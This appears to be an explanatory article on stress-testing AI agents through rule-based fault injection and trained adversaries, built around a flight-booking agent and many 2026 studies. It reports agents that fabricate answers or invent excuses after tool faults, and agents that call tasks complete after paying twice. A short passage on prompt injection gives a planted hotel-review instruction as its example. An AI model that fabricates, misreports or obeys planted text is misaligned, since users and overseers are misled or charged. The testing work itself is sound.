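# Rule-based fault injection and learned adversarial agents for stress-testing AI components

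## Faults, adversaries and the questions a stress test can answer

Stress-testing an AI component means running it in worse conditions than it normally meets and recording what it does. The component may be a language model that books travel, a controller that switches lines on a power grid, or the software that steers a car. Testers have two main ways to create these conditions. In fault injection, a person writes rules that introduce faults, such as a timeout at a certain step or a corrupted sensor reading. In learned adversarial testing, developers train a second AI to find inputs that make the first one go wrong. Both methods draw on several decades of work on dependable computing, and most of their vocabulary comes from it.

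### Faults and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that can lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Some errors never affect the service. For example, a corrupted record does no harm if no program reads it. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies these definitions to AI, where a model that produces text with the wrong meaning has failed, as has one that is offline.

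Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Suppose a user asks a travel-booking agent, a language model with access to the web services of several airlines and a payment provider, for a direct flight from Lisbon to Vienna for under 200 euros. The agent needs about ten tool calls (requests to outside programs) to search for flights, read the fare rules, hold a seat, pay and fetch the confirmation. The search service's documentation gives the wrong name for the "direct flights only" filter. The agent sends the filter under that name, and the server ignores it and returns a normal-looking list that includes connections through Frankfurt. The server has failed because it did not fulfil the request it received. For the agent, the list is a fault. If the agent notices the stopover and searches again, the fault does not cause it to fail. If it buys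 the Frankfurt ticket, the agent has failed, and its failure is a fault for whatever software plans the rest of the trip.

Real servers sometimes return a success code with a result that does not match the request. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs (the interfaces through which programs query a service). Eleven responded this way to at least one mistake, and one count was 691 times too large.

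Avižienis and colleagues also separate signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones, and the difference matters a great deal for language models. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made a model call a tool that always returned something unusable. Suppose the booking agent asks for a fare and gets "#Zx!!". It can report that the fare service returned an unreadable value, decline with a made-up excuse such as having no permission to look up fares, pass the garbage on with a warning, or state a fare without any warning. Sethi and colleagues count the made-up excuse and the unqualified fare as dishonest. Under an ordinary deployment prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest replies when the tool's response carried an error status, but 45.3% of its replies were dishonest when the status was "ok" and a redaction marker replaced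 the value.

### From circuit pins to live services

Fault injection began with hardware in the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and observed the effects. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, describes many more methods in use by 1997. Some laboratories forced voltages onto a chip's pins or exposed the chip to heavy-ion radiation. Others used software to overwrite registers and memory while a program ran, which needed no expensive equipment and could also target applications and operating systems.

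Random testing of software has a more accidental origin. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) began on a stormy night, when one of the researchers was working from home over a telephone line. Noise on the line scrambled his commands and, to his surprise, crashed programs. The team then wrote a generator of random characters called fuzz and fed its output to 88 standard Unix utilities. On each version of Unix that they tested at length, between 24% and 33% of the utilities crashed or hung. Miller and others repeated the tests some thirty years later, and *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Wilson, 2021) reports failure rates of 12% on Linux, 15% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD, caused by much the same programming mistakes.

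Netflix applied the idea to live services. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the company's Chaos Monkey program, which picks servers at random from those serving customers and shuts them down. It runs only during working hours, so that engineers are around to respond. Other Netflix experiments make a service fail for a small group of users and compare them with a control group.

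Researchers have now adapted all three traditions to AI. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies chaos engineering to language-model agents, with configurable fault profiles that list which faults may occur and how often. *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses before the agent receives them. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) is closest to the hardware work. In each faulted run, the experimenters flip two random bits in one of the model's weights. Their 6,814 runs include some without faults for comparison.

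### Why AI components are harder to test

Unlike the Unix utilities, which crashed visibly, a language model that receives bad data often returns a fluent paragraph. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected nine types of fault into 30 multi-step tasks and observed four agents over 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of those runs ended with a wrong answer that the agent stated as fact. In one run, a truncated file read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

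The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. Truncated but plausible data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system denied access outright, the agent fabricated in 15.3% of runs and admitted that it had no answer in 78.1%. Kaynar and colleagues think that the agents mostly fail when they first encounter a fault, because in 91% of the runs with a partial or malformed result, the agent repeated the call at most once.

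Newer models still fail this way. Dip and colleagues found that three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 70.2% of silently faulted runs. Seven open-weight models were wrong in 74.0%, and attaching a plain warning that the result had failed a consistency check lowered that only to 70.1%. Conventional safeguards may not catch such answers either. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic governance checks. The tests passed throughout most of the incidents, and people found roughly 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output. That percentage comes from a single system and may not apply to others.

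Another difficulty is that the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of software-repair tasks, repeating each configuration ten times. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical repetitions. Results still varied at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. One agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five.

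A single pass under an injected fault is weak evidence that an agent can handle the fault. An agent that fails one time in ten will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time. Testers also need repeated runs without the fault, or they will blame the fault for failures that would have happened anyway.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Every test needs a test oracle, the rule or judge that decides whether a run passed. Miller and colleagues counted a program as failing if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct. Netflix judges its tests by how many people start a video each second.

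Neither idea helps much with the booking agent, which exits normally and charges the card whether or not it bought the right flight. Its oracle has to check the booking itself, including whether the customer paid twice. It also needs a rule for cases where the agent books nothing and explains why. That is presumably a pass if the airline's system was down all day, and a failure if one retry would have worked. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and here the tester has to decide what counts as a failure before the runs start.

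Grading is much easier when the right answer is known. Dip and colleagues asked their agents how many of 400 catalogue records met certain conditions, so they could grade each answer by comparing two numbers. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour, and the models agreed on 67% of them, a kappa of 0.58 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). When the same models instead compared the final answers with the known truth, they agreed on 94%, a kappa of 0.91.

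*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs may contain the same fault and end in the same result even though the agent had different information in each. A later call might have shown the booking agent the true fare before it paid, after it paid, or not at all. An oracle that checks only the final booking, however reliable, cannot distinguish a careless agent from one that had no way of knowing the true fare before paying.

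### Accidents and opponents

The misnamed filter and the garbled fare were accidents, but a prompt injection is deliberate. Someone places text in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent will follow that text instead of its user. For example, a hotel review might contain an instruction for booking agents to add the most expensive insurance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns engineered attacks, from fault robustness, which concerns infrastructure breakdowns.

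Avižienis and colleagues fit accidental faults and attacks into one scheme by treating an attack as a malicious external fault. This describes the mechanics well, since the same test software can deliver either, and a false fare looks identical whether it comes from a rounding bug or a fraudster. But a server breaks in the same way whatever the agent's weaknesses are, while an attacker chooses a sentence because it works on this agent, aims it at the payment step, and writes another after the developers block the first. It may be possible to count how often accidents happen, but the rate of attacks depends on what attackers stand to gain, and it will probably rise once one of them succeeds.

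### Four ways to generate a test

A test generator produces the stressful inputs, and there are four obvious candidates for the booking agent. The simplest is a fixed script that returns a timeout the first time the agent asks to hold a seat, even though the hold went through, and then lets the second request pass. Every run contains the same fault at the same point, so the tester knows exactly which fault the agent survived.

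A random sampler decides at each call whether to inject a fault, with perhaps a 3% chance of a timeout and a 1% chance of a truncated list. Over time it will produce combinations that no one thought to write down. It is also wasteful, since at those rates about two thirds of ten-call bookings will contain no fault.

A search uses the results so far to pick the next test. If a late payment confirmation nearly made the agent pay twice, the search tries a longer delay, or the same delay together with a lost message. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) mentions two related methods for ordinary software. FATE explores combinations of failures at the points where a program reads and writes data, and lineage-driven fault injection targets the dependencies whose loss is most likely to spoil the outcome.

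The trained adversary is a model. It might learn to write airline notices that lead the agent to buy the wrong ticket through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a reward for each failure it causes. A search produces a list of inputs that worked, while a trained adversary can also write new ones for itineraries it has not seen, although training it first takes time and compute.

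### Three questions

People who ask whether an agent is robust may want to know whether it survives a particular known fault, what an opponent could make it do at worst, or how often it will fail in use.

For known faults, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer a simple measure: accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. If the booking agent completes 90 of 100 trips normally and 72 of 100 when the hold service times out, it scores 0.8. That is useful for comparing two versions of the agent. It is not a failure rate, because the tester decided how often the timeout occurred. The rate in use is a sum over all conditions, including the one where nothing is broken:

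P(failure in use) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure given that condition)

Fault injection estimates the last factor but gives no information about the first, the operational distribution, which is how often each situation occurs in real use. Hsueh and colleagues made this point in 1997, noting that injection does not yield measures such as the mean time between failures.

How often each fault occurs can change the overall failure rate several-fold. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with truncated data and 6.1% of runs with a locked database. If nine faults in ten are locked databases and the rest are truncations, the fabrication rate among faulted runs is about 9%. If the proportions are reversed, the same test results give a rate of about 35%. Dip and colleagues show that the overall fault rate also matters. Their unguarded agents were wrong in 74.0% of runs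 when every run contained a fault, but only 24.6% of their answers were wrong when a quarter of tasks contained one.

A successful attack has a similar limitation. If a trained adversary needs a thousand attempts to find a notice that makes the agent buy the wrong ticket, the developers know that such a notice exists, but not how many customers will encounter one. They learn even less if the adversary fails, because a better one, or the same one with more time, might have succeeded. A failed attack also doesn't show whether the agent can handle known faults such as timeouts, which an adversary allowed to edit only hotel reviews can't cause.

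Even a large sample of ordinary use does not cover everything. If the agent handles 10,000 randomly sampled real bookings without one wrong purchase, then with 95% confidence its rate of wrong purchases on such bookings is below about 3 in 10,000. Such averages can still hide rare disasters, which is why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score. Their study does not cover adversarial attacks. The bound does not apply to attacks either, because an opponent does not choose bookings at random and may send a sentence that appears in none of the 10,000 but causes a wrong purchase every time.

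## How a failure injection script is built

Even the fixed script that times out the booking agent's first seat hold involves several choices. Its author has to settle them before anyone else can run the test and get comparable results:

| Choice | Setting in this script |
|---|---|
| Where to intercept | The agent's calls to the seat-hold tool |
| What to change | Place the hold, discard the airline's reply and return a timeout |
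| When, and for how long | Once, at the first hold request of each run |
| Random seed | None for the fault, because its timing is fixed |
| Control | The same trips through the same wrapper, with the fault switched off |
| What counts as a pass | One confirmed seat and one payment |

Each setting affects what the test can find. If the script returned the timeout without placing the hold, a retry would always be safe, and the test could never catch an agent that ends up with two seats.

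### Where to intercept

Testers usually place the script at a boundary between the agent and something it depends on, so that they don't have to alter the agent. One such boundary is the tool call, where *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) puts a thin wrapper around the function that runs each tool. The agent calls the wrapper as if it were the tool, and the wrapper can reject the call, delay it or alter the result before returning it.

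A script can also sit between the agent's software and its language model, where it can imitate a rate limit or a garbled reply. AgentChaos, a tool cited in *When Messages Go Wrong*, works at this point. *When Messages Go Wrong* concerns systems of several agents, and its interceptor acts between one agent writing a message and another reading it. The interceptor leaves the opening message unchanged because the agents might never start work without it.

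*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into multi-agent systems in three ways. It edits prompts before the run starts, for example by replacing "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". It rewrites an agent's output before another agent or a tool receives it. It also reroutes messages without changing their content, for instance by sending one message many times.

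In automated driving, the script can alter the sensor readings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 routines that degrade data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). Each routine reproduces the symptom of a fault, such as a blurred image or missing laser returns, at one of four severity levels. The toolkit also labels each frame with the fault it contains, so testers can check whether a fault detector was right. Possenti and colleagues demonstrate the routines on recorded drives. A recording does not respond to steering, so testers would need a simulator or a test track to see how the faults affect the driving.

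The wrapper's position also determines which safeguards the test exercises. Many programs that connect to web services automatically retry failed requests. If the wrapper sits between such a program and the agent, the retries can't fix an injected timeout, so the agent sees more timeouts than it would in use. If the wrapper sits between the program and the network, the retries may fix the fault before the agent sees it.

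### What to change

The script can make a fault obvious or hard to notice, and ChaosLLM's results show that this choice matters. Iannillo tested agents built on three OpenAI models with five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. The wrapper could make a tool unreachable, slow or completely unresponsive. It could also scramble the tool's answer, or shift it slightly so that it was wrong but plausible. Iannillo ran each combination of model, task and fault three times, for a total of 225 runs, or 45 per fault.

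| Injected fault | Correct answers out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Slow tool | 45 |
| Scrambled answer | 37 |
| Unreachable tool | 31 |
| Slightly wrong answer | 20 |
| Unresponsive tool | 15 |

In 24 of the 25 unsuccessful runs where the tool returned a slightly wrong answer, the agent gave the user a wrong result. When the tool's answer was badly scrambled, the agents mostly ignored it and solved the problem themselves. The perfect score for slow tools depends on the settings, since each run had 60 seconds and the tool always replied in time.

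Iannillo found that in all 15 runs where the agent answered correctly with an unresponsive tool, it never called the tool. It did the arithmetic itself, so the fault never occurred. These runs therefore provide no evidence about how the agent handles a tool that hangs.

A fixed rule can shift a number or cut a list short, but it cannot easily write a convincing false summary. Jia and colleagues therefore use a second language model, guided by templates, to write some of their corruptions. This model might present a likely claim as certain, or replace a verified fact with a plausible false one. But it may write something different each time, so a tester who wants to repeat a run exactly has to save the corrupted text.

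### How long the fault lasts

A permanent fault affects every matching call from its start until the end of the run. A transient fault affects only one call. An intermittent fault recurs in bursts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP-Injector, a tool that offers all three as schedules. In the earlier ChaosLLM, every fault lasts for the whole run.

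The schedule determines how the agent should respond, since a retry gets past a single failure but not an all-day outage. An agent that always retries will look excellent in a test with only transient faults.

For an intermittent fault, the script needs two probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that a burst starts at the next call when the service is healthy, and *d* the chance that the burst ends at the next call when the service is faulty. In the long run, the share of faulty calls is

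a / (a + d)

and the average burst lasts 1/d calls. If a = 0.075 and d = 0.3, a fifth of all calls are faulty, in bursts that average about 3.3 calls. An agent that retries immediately after a fault then fails again 70% of the time. If the same number of faults struck at random, independently of one another, the retry would fail only 20% of the time. A test that specifies a 20% fault rate without specifying the schedule therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

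### Which calls to affect

A script also needs conditions that pick out the calls to change. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that reads these conditions from a configuration file. Each rule names a boundary (a model call, a tool call, or sending or receiving a message), the circumstances in which the rule applies, and the action to take. The circumstances can include the phase of the work, the acting agent, the sender and recipient of a message, and the channel. One rule might delay messages from the planning agent to the coding agent by one second, but only during the planning phase.

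The available actions depend on the boundary. The injection tool can delay, drop or shorten an outgoing message. It can make a tool call time out, return malformed data or report that the called tool is not installed. It can also make model calls hit a rate limit or a network error. Because the rules are separate from the agents' code, a tester can run the same system under a new set of faults without modifying it again.

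*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies the target more narrowly, by the task input and the number of the call, so a tester can corrupt the third search on one particular trip and leave everything else unchanged.

The outcome can depend heavily on which call the script disrupts. In one group of tasks in *When Messages Go Wrong*, two of the three workflow designs still succeeded 34.7% to 75.9% of the time when the experimenters dropped a message carrying a tool's result, but both failed every time when the experimenters dropped the later message that passed evidence to a checking agent.

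### Random faults, seeds and logs

A random sampler draws on a fault profile, which sets the duration of each type of fault as well as its probability, and the number of faults varies between runs. Suppose that each of the booking agent's ten calls has a 20% chance of a fault, independently of the others. The chance that a booking meets at least one fault is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

and the average number of faults is 10 × 0.2 = 2. About 11% of bookings meet no fault, while 32% meet three or more. If the faults came in the bursts described above, the average would still be two, but only about 60% of bookings would meet any.

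Suppose the agent recovers from 80% of the independent faults and makes no other mistakes. Each call then has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 probability of a fault that the agent doesn't recover from, so it completes 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, of its ten-call bookings. On tasks with three calls, the same agent would score 88%. A score under random faults depends on the length of the tasks as well as on the agent, so scores from two benchmarks are hard to compare even if both use a 20% fault rate.

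The number of faults also varies by chance. Over 20 bookings, an agent will meet 40 faults on average, but one version of the agent could easily meet 34 and the next 46. A developer might then wrongly conclude that an update had made the agent worse. The usual remedy is a random seed, a starting number that makes the sampler produce the same sequence of draws each time.

Two runs with the same seed can still differ. If the new version makes one extra search at the start, every later draw shifts by one, and the fault that hit the payment now hits something else. The tester can prevent this by computing each draw from the seed, the tool's name and how many times that tool has been called, so that the second payment request always gets the same draw. The language model's own randomness remains, so testers still need repeated runs.

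They also need a log of the faults that actually occurred. Without one, Iannillo could not have known that the agents had avoided the unresponsive tool. *When Messages Go Wrong* keeps a similar record and marks a fault as not applied if the run ends before it reaches the chosen message. A log can also expose a mistake in the schedule. Intermittent faults had 8% of the weight in MCP-Injector's profile, but Iannillo and colleagues found that these faults accounted for only 6 of the 1,905 that occurred.

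Zhang and colleagues go further and check that each fault left the expected trace. They compare every faulty run with a clean run on the same input. When they delayed a tool by about 15 seconds, the median timing difference was 15.0 seconds. When they added the same delay to a request from one agent to another, the difference ranged from −3 to +26 seconds because the second agent's working time varied so much. The fault occurred in those runs, but it would often be missed by looking only at the timing.

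### The control run

The clean runs should pass through the same wrapper as the faulty ones, with the wrapper instructed to change nothing. Otherwise the tester may mistake a side effect of the wrapper, such as a slight delay, for an effect of the fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* sends its clean runs through the interceptor this way.

Agents vary so much from run to run that one clean run per task is rarely enough. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* used 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty runs for each task.

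Seyedghorban and colleagues' results show why clean runs matter. They delayed a single step by one second and measured how much longer the whole job took, on 30 programming tasks with five runs per condition. In a small demonstration with two agents, delaying the planner's model call added 1.05 seconds on average, and delaying the message between the agents added 1.30 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system in which several agents design, write and test software together, the same delays added an average of 48 and 59 seconds, respectively.

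Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay cascading through many later steps. That may be part of the explanation, but a one-second pause does not change the text the agents read. The medians were also much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the average. Comparing two sets of clean ChatDev runs would show how large a difference arises without injection.

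### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench*, published in January 2026, combines many of these choices. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer called Bob, and the database contains two flights, priced at 500 and 300.

The benchmark's main list contains eight types of fault. Two are network problems, namely timeouts and dropped connections. Two are rate limits, a soft one that clears and a hard one such as a suspended account. The other four affect the data the tool returns, which may be incomplete, missing, out of date, or in a changed format.

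A wrapper around each tool follows the same procedure at every call:

1. Draw a random number and use it to select a fault from the profile, or no fault.
2. If there is no fault, run the tool and return its result.
3. If a retry could clear the fault, return an error message without running the tool.
4. For any other fault, run the tool and return an altered version of its result.

The experiments used two fault intensities, λ (lambda) = 0, with no faults, and λ = 0.2, where 17.5% of calls are faulty. Timeouts and soft rate limits each make up a quarter of those faults, partial results a fifth, and format changes and stale data 15% each. The procedure draws faults independently for each call, so it does not produce lasting outages or bursts.

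*ReliabilityBench* also rewords the tasks, and ε (epsilon) measures how heavily. At ε = 0.1, the agent receives instructions with synonyms, different date formats and reordered conditions. At ε = 0.2, the instructions also contain paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The third quantity, k, is the number of times the agent has to succeed in a row. Together they define what the benchmark calls a reliability surface:

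R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of P(all k runs succeed, given rewording ε and faults λ)

The experiments used only k = 2, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, so the measured surface has six points per agent.

The test oracle checks the final state of the database rather than what the agent writes. For the Paris trip, it checks that the cheaper flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. This is reliable and allows the agent to reach the goal through any sequence of steps, but it is incomplete, because an agent that booked both flights would also pass.

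The main experiment tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reflects on its failures. There were 480 runs per model, covering 20 tasks, three levels of rewording, two levels of faults and both designs, with each combination run twice. Another 320 runs tested particular types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280.

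In the benchmark's headline result, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heavier rewording. Each figure appears to combine 160 runs, half of them with injected faults, which would mean successes fell from 155 to 141. Both groups contain the same proportion of runs with faults, so the injected faults do not explain the difference.

*ReliabilityBench* reports that performance fell by 7.5% for ReAct and 10.0% for Reflexion when the fault parameter λ rose from 0 to 0.2. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%), although Reflexion made more extra calls per fault. The paper suggests that ReAct's simpler retries work better, which is plausible. But if the two designs were equally good at recovering and each fault were independent, a gap in recovery rates at least this large would still appear about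 one time in eight.

The comparison between fault types is even weaker. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with only timeouts, 78 with only partial results, 75 with only rate limits and 77 with a mixture. *ReliabilityBench* concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the best and worst results differ by only four runs. The 20 tasks are also short and artificial, and both models are several generations old, so the benchmark's design is more useful today than its results.

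### What scripts do well, and what they miss

The main advantage of a script is that the tester knows what went wrong, because they injected the fault. *AgentCheck* uses this to test repairs. It records the tools' responses during a clean run, then replays them with one response changed. After the developer adds a fix, the replay repeats the same fault at the same point. If the agent departs from the recorded path, its new calls go to the real tools.

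For the weakest of the study's five agents, an automatic retry raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. The pass rate for stale data stayed at around 3 or 4 in 10 with every fix the experimenters tried. A retry would not be expected to help there, since asking again for an out-of-date population figure does not make it current. A developer who measured only the overall success rate could easily miss that the retry fixed timeouts but not stale data.

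Scripts are also cheap to rerun. All 1,280 runs of *ReliabilityBench* cost less than $10. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends running such tests at least monthly and blocking a release that fails them. It also recommends writing down criteria in advance, including which backup should take over, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take.

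A script tests only the faults that someone thought to write. Random sampling produces new combinations and timings of those faults, but no new kinds. In *ReliabilityBench*, for instance, the wrapper returns a timeout without running the tool, so no number of runs would reveal an agent that pays twice when a payment succeeds but the reply is lost, unless someone added a rule for that fault.

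## Cascading and multi-fault scenarios

The missing rule for lost payment replies, which takes only a few lines to add, injects one fault, but that fault can start a chain in which the agent retries, pays twice and uses up the customer's card limit. Testers call such a chain cascading, but they often use the same word for unrelated faults that coincide in one run and for one cause that produces several faults at once. Each of the three needs its own kind of script because they differ in what the tester has to break and how often the combination is likely to occur.

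### Two unrelated faults

Suppose the booking agent normally needs ten tool calls and may make at most 13. The script truncates the reply to the first flight search and returns a rate-limit error the first two times the agent tries to pay. A careful agent makes two extra searches because of the truncated list and two extra payment requests because of the rate limit. It can finish in 12 calls with either fault alone, but would need 14 with both, so it runs out of calls with a seat on hold and no ticket.

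Unrelated faults can interact in this way when both use up the same resource, such as time, calls or space in the model's context. However, they rarely coincide. If 2% of bookings encounter the truncated list and 3% hit the rate limit, about 6 bookings in 10,000 encounter both.

### One outage, several faults

Now give the agent a second airline to fall back on, and let both airlines sell seats through the same reservation platform. The script needs a single switch, which turns the platform off after the first search:

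1. The agent tries to hold a seat with the first airline, and the request times out.
2. It tries the second airline, and that request times out too.
3. It tries to look up whether the first hold went through, and the lookup fails as well.

The payment provider still works, so the agent could charge the card for a seat it does not have. To pass, it must charge nothing and tell the customer what happened.

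If each airline is unreachable for 1% of bookings and the outages are independent, both are unreachable for 1 booking in 10,000. If four fifths of each airline's outages start in a platform they share, both are unreachable for about 80 bookings in 10,000. A sampler that draws every fault separately, like the one in *ReliabilityBench*, would produce these simultaneous outages far too rarely.

A common cause can also defeat a backup that works perfectly in simpler tests. *When Messages Go Wrong* compares a workflow that passes evidence along a single line of agents to a decision-maker with one that adds a second, direct path to the decision-maker. The experimenters corrupted the evidence and counted successes in 18 runs per condition. Half the conditions included a protection that resends lost messages and fetches suspicious evidence again.

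| Deliveries corrupted | One path | One path, protected | Two paths | Two paths, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hand-over | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First hand-over and recovery deliveries | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who stopped after the top row would have concluded that either safeguard was enough.

### One lost confirmation, two payments

The cascade also starts with a single fault, but the agent's own reaction does the damage:

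1. The agent asks the payment provider to charge 180 euros.
2. The wrapper passes the request on, and the provider charges the card.
3. The wrapper discards the provider's reply and returns a timeout.
4. The agent takes the timeout for a refusal and sends the request again.
5. The provider treats this as a new purchase and charges another 180 euros.
6. The agent receives the second confirmation and reports that the trip is booked.

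The script causes only step 3. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes the same sequence with an invoice and points out that the agent could make two mistakes besides retrying. It could assume that the payment went through when it did not, or refund a payment that never happened. The script therefore needs a second version in which the timeout arrives before the provider charges anything, because otherwise an agent that never retries would get a perfect score.

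Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials with nine recent models in a sandbox of six simulated services. The sandbox produced identical timeouts whether or not the action had taken effect. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked the service's records before retrying. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs.

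That check fails when a request is slow. Suppose the first payment is still in transit when the agent looks at the list of charges. The list is empty, so the agent pays again, and then the first payment arrives. With delays like this, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem unless the service limits how long a request may stay in transit. The agent must eventually resend a lost request to finish the job, but without a limit, a request that isn't lost can be delayed past that point. The agent sees the same evidence in both cases, so it resends the delayed request too and duplicates the action.

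The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request so that the server carries it out only once, even if it arrives several times. When Li let every action accept a key, duplicates from slow requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models. Almost all the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. Payment providers such as Stripe already accept keys, so a simulated provider that ignores them would exaggerate the risk of duplicates.

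Li's instructions also asked the agents to perform each action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve. A scenario should therefore use the same instructions the agent will have in deployment. The scenario's oracle should count the charges in the provider's ledger, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

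Whether a retry does harm depends partly on the service that receives it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports on runs in which agents mishandled a fault in a request that changes data. The repeated request took effect again in 41.3% of those runs, and the application refused it in 51.2%.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) fed 96 recorded model responses into the software that carries out an agent's actions, and injected ten classes of fault over 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In a follow-up test, replies were lost or delayed after the action had taken effect. On each platform, the three simpler versions of the software each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version never did. The 66% rate depends on the mix of actions tested. The simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never repeated a change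 to a case's status, because the target checked the old status first and rejected the second request.

### Too many combinations

Suppose a tester has 10 types of fault and 20 points in the booking where each could occur. That gives 10 × 20 = 200 single faults, 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs and 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 triples. With ten one-minute runs of each, the single faults take about 33 hours, the pairs 138 days and the triples 25 years. Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total machine time.

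Even these numbers are incomplete because they include only the possible injection points in a fault-free run. After a timeout, the agent may open the payment-status page, which it never does otherwise, and a fault can occur there too.

### Choosing what to run

Testers can reduce the number of runs by putting several faults in each one, arranged so that every pair occurs together at least once. If each of the 20 points can have one of the 10 faults or none, any two points have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of settings, so the tester needs at least 121 runs. Standard constructions use fewer than 250. This works well for testing software settings, but a typical run would contain about 18 faults, and few agents would get past the first handful. With a limit of four faults per run, each run covers only six pairs, so covering the 19,000 pairs of faults at different points takes at least 3,167 runs.

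Lineage-driven fault injection starts from a successful run and works backwards to find what the success depended on. In a flight-booking task, for example, the booking needed a seat hold and a payment, and the agent could have learned of the ticket from either the payment reply or the airline's booking page. Three small sets of faults could therefore have prevented the success: losing the hold, losing the payment, or losing both the reply and the booking page. The tester doesn't need to try losing the reply and a hotel review, because the booking page would still be available. If the agent succeeds despite one of the chosen sets, the tester finds the other route to the goal in the agent's log, adds it, and recomputes the sets. This repeats until the agent fails or no untested set remains.

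This reasoning assumes that a component will use good information if it has it, which is reasonable for ordinary programs but less so for language models when two sources disagree. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, adding the second path raised success by about 66 percentage points when the evidence on the main path was lost. It raised success by only about 42 points when that evidence was corrupted, although the second path still carried a correct copy.

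A tester can also hold the second fault back until the first has changed the agent's behaviour. For example, the script drops the payment reply, waits for the agent to open the payment-status page, and then returns an old copy of it. Suppose 60 of the 200 single faults trigger some kind of recovery, with about three extra calls each. Trying all ten fault types on those calls takes 60 × 3 × 10 = 1,800 combinations, many of which are not in the list of 19,900 pairs. *AgentCheck*'s replay could reduce the work by restoring the run up to the first fault. But this method skips faults the agent does not react to. An agent that accepts a truncated list of flights never starts to recover, and the harm may appear only when a later fault removes its chance to notice the missing flights. A learned adversary can search for such sequences without waiting for a visible reaction.

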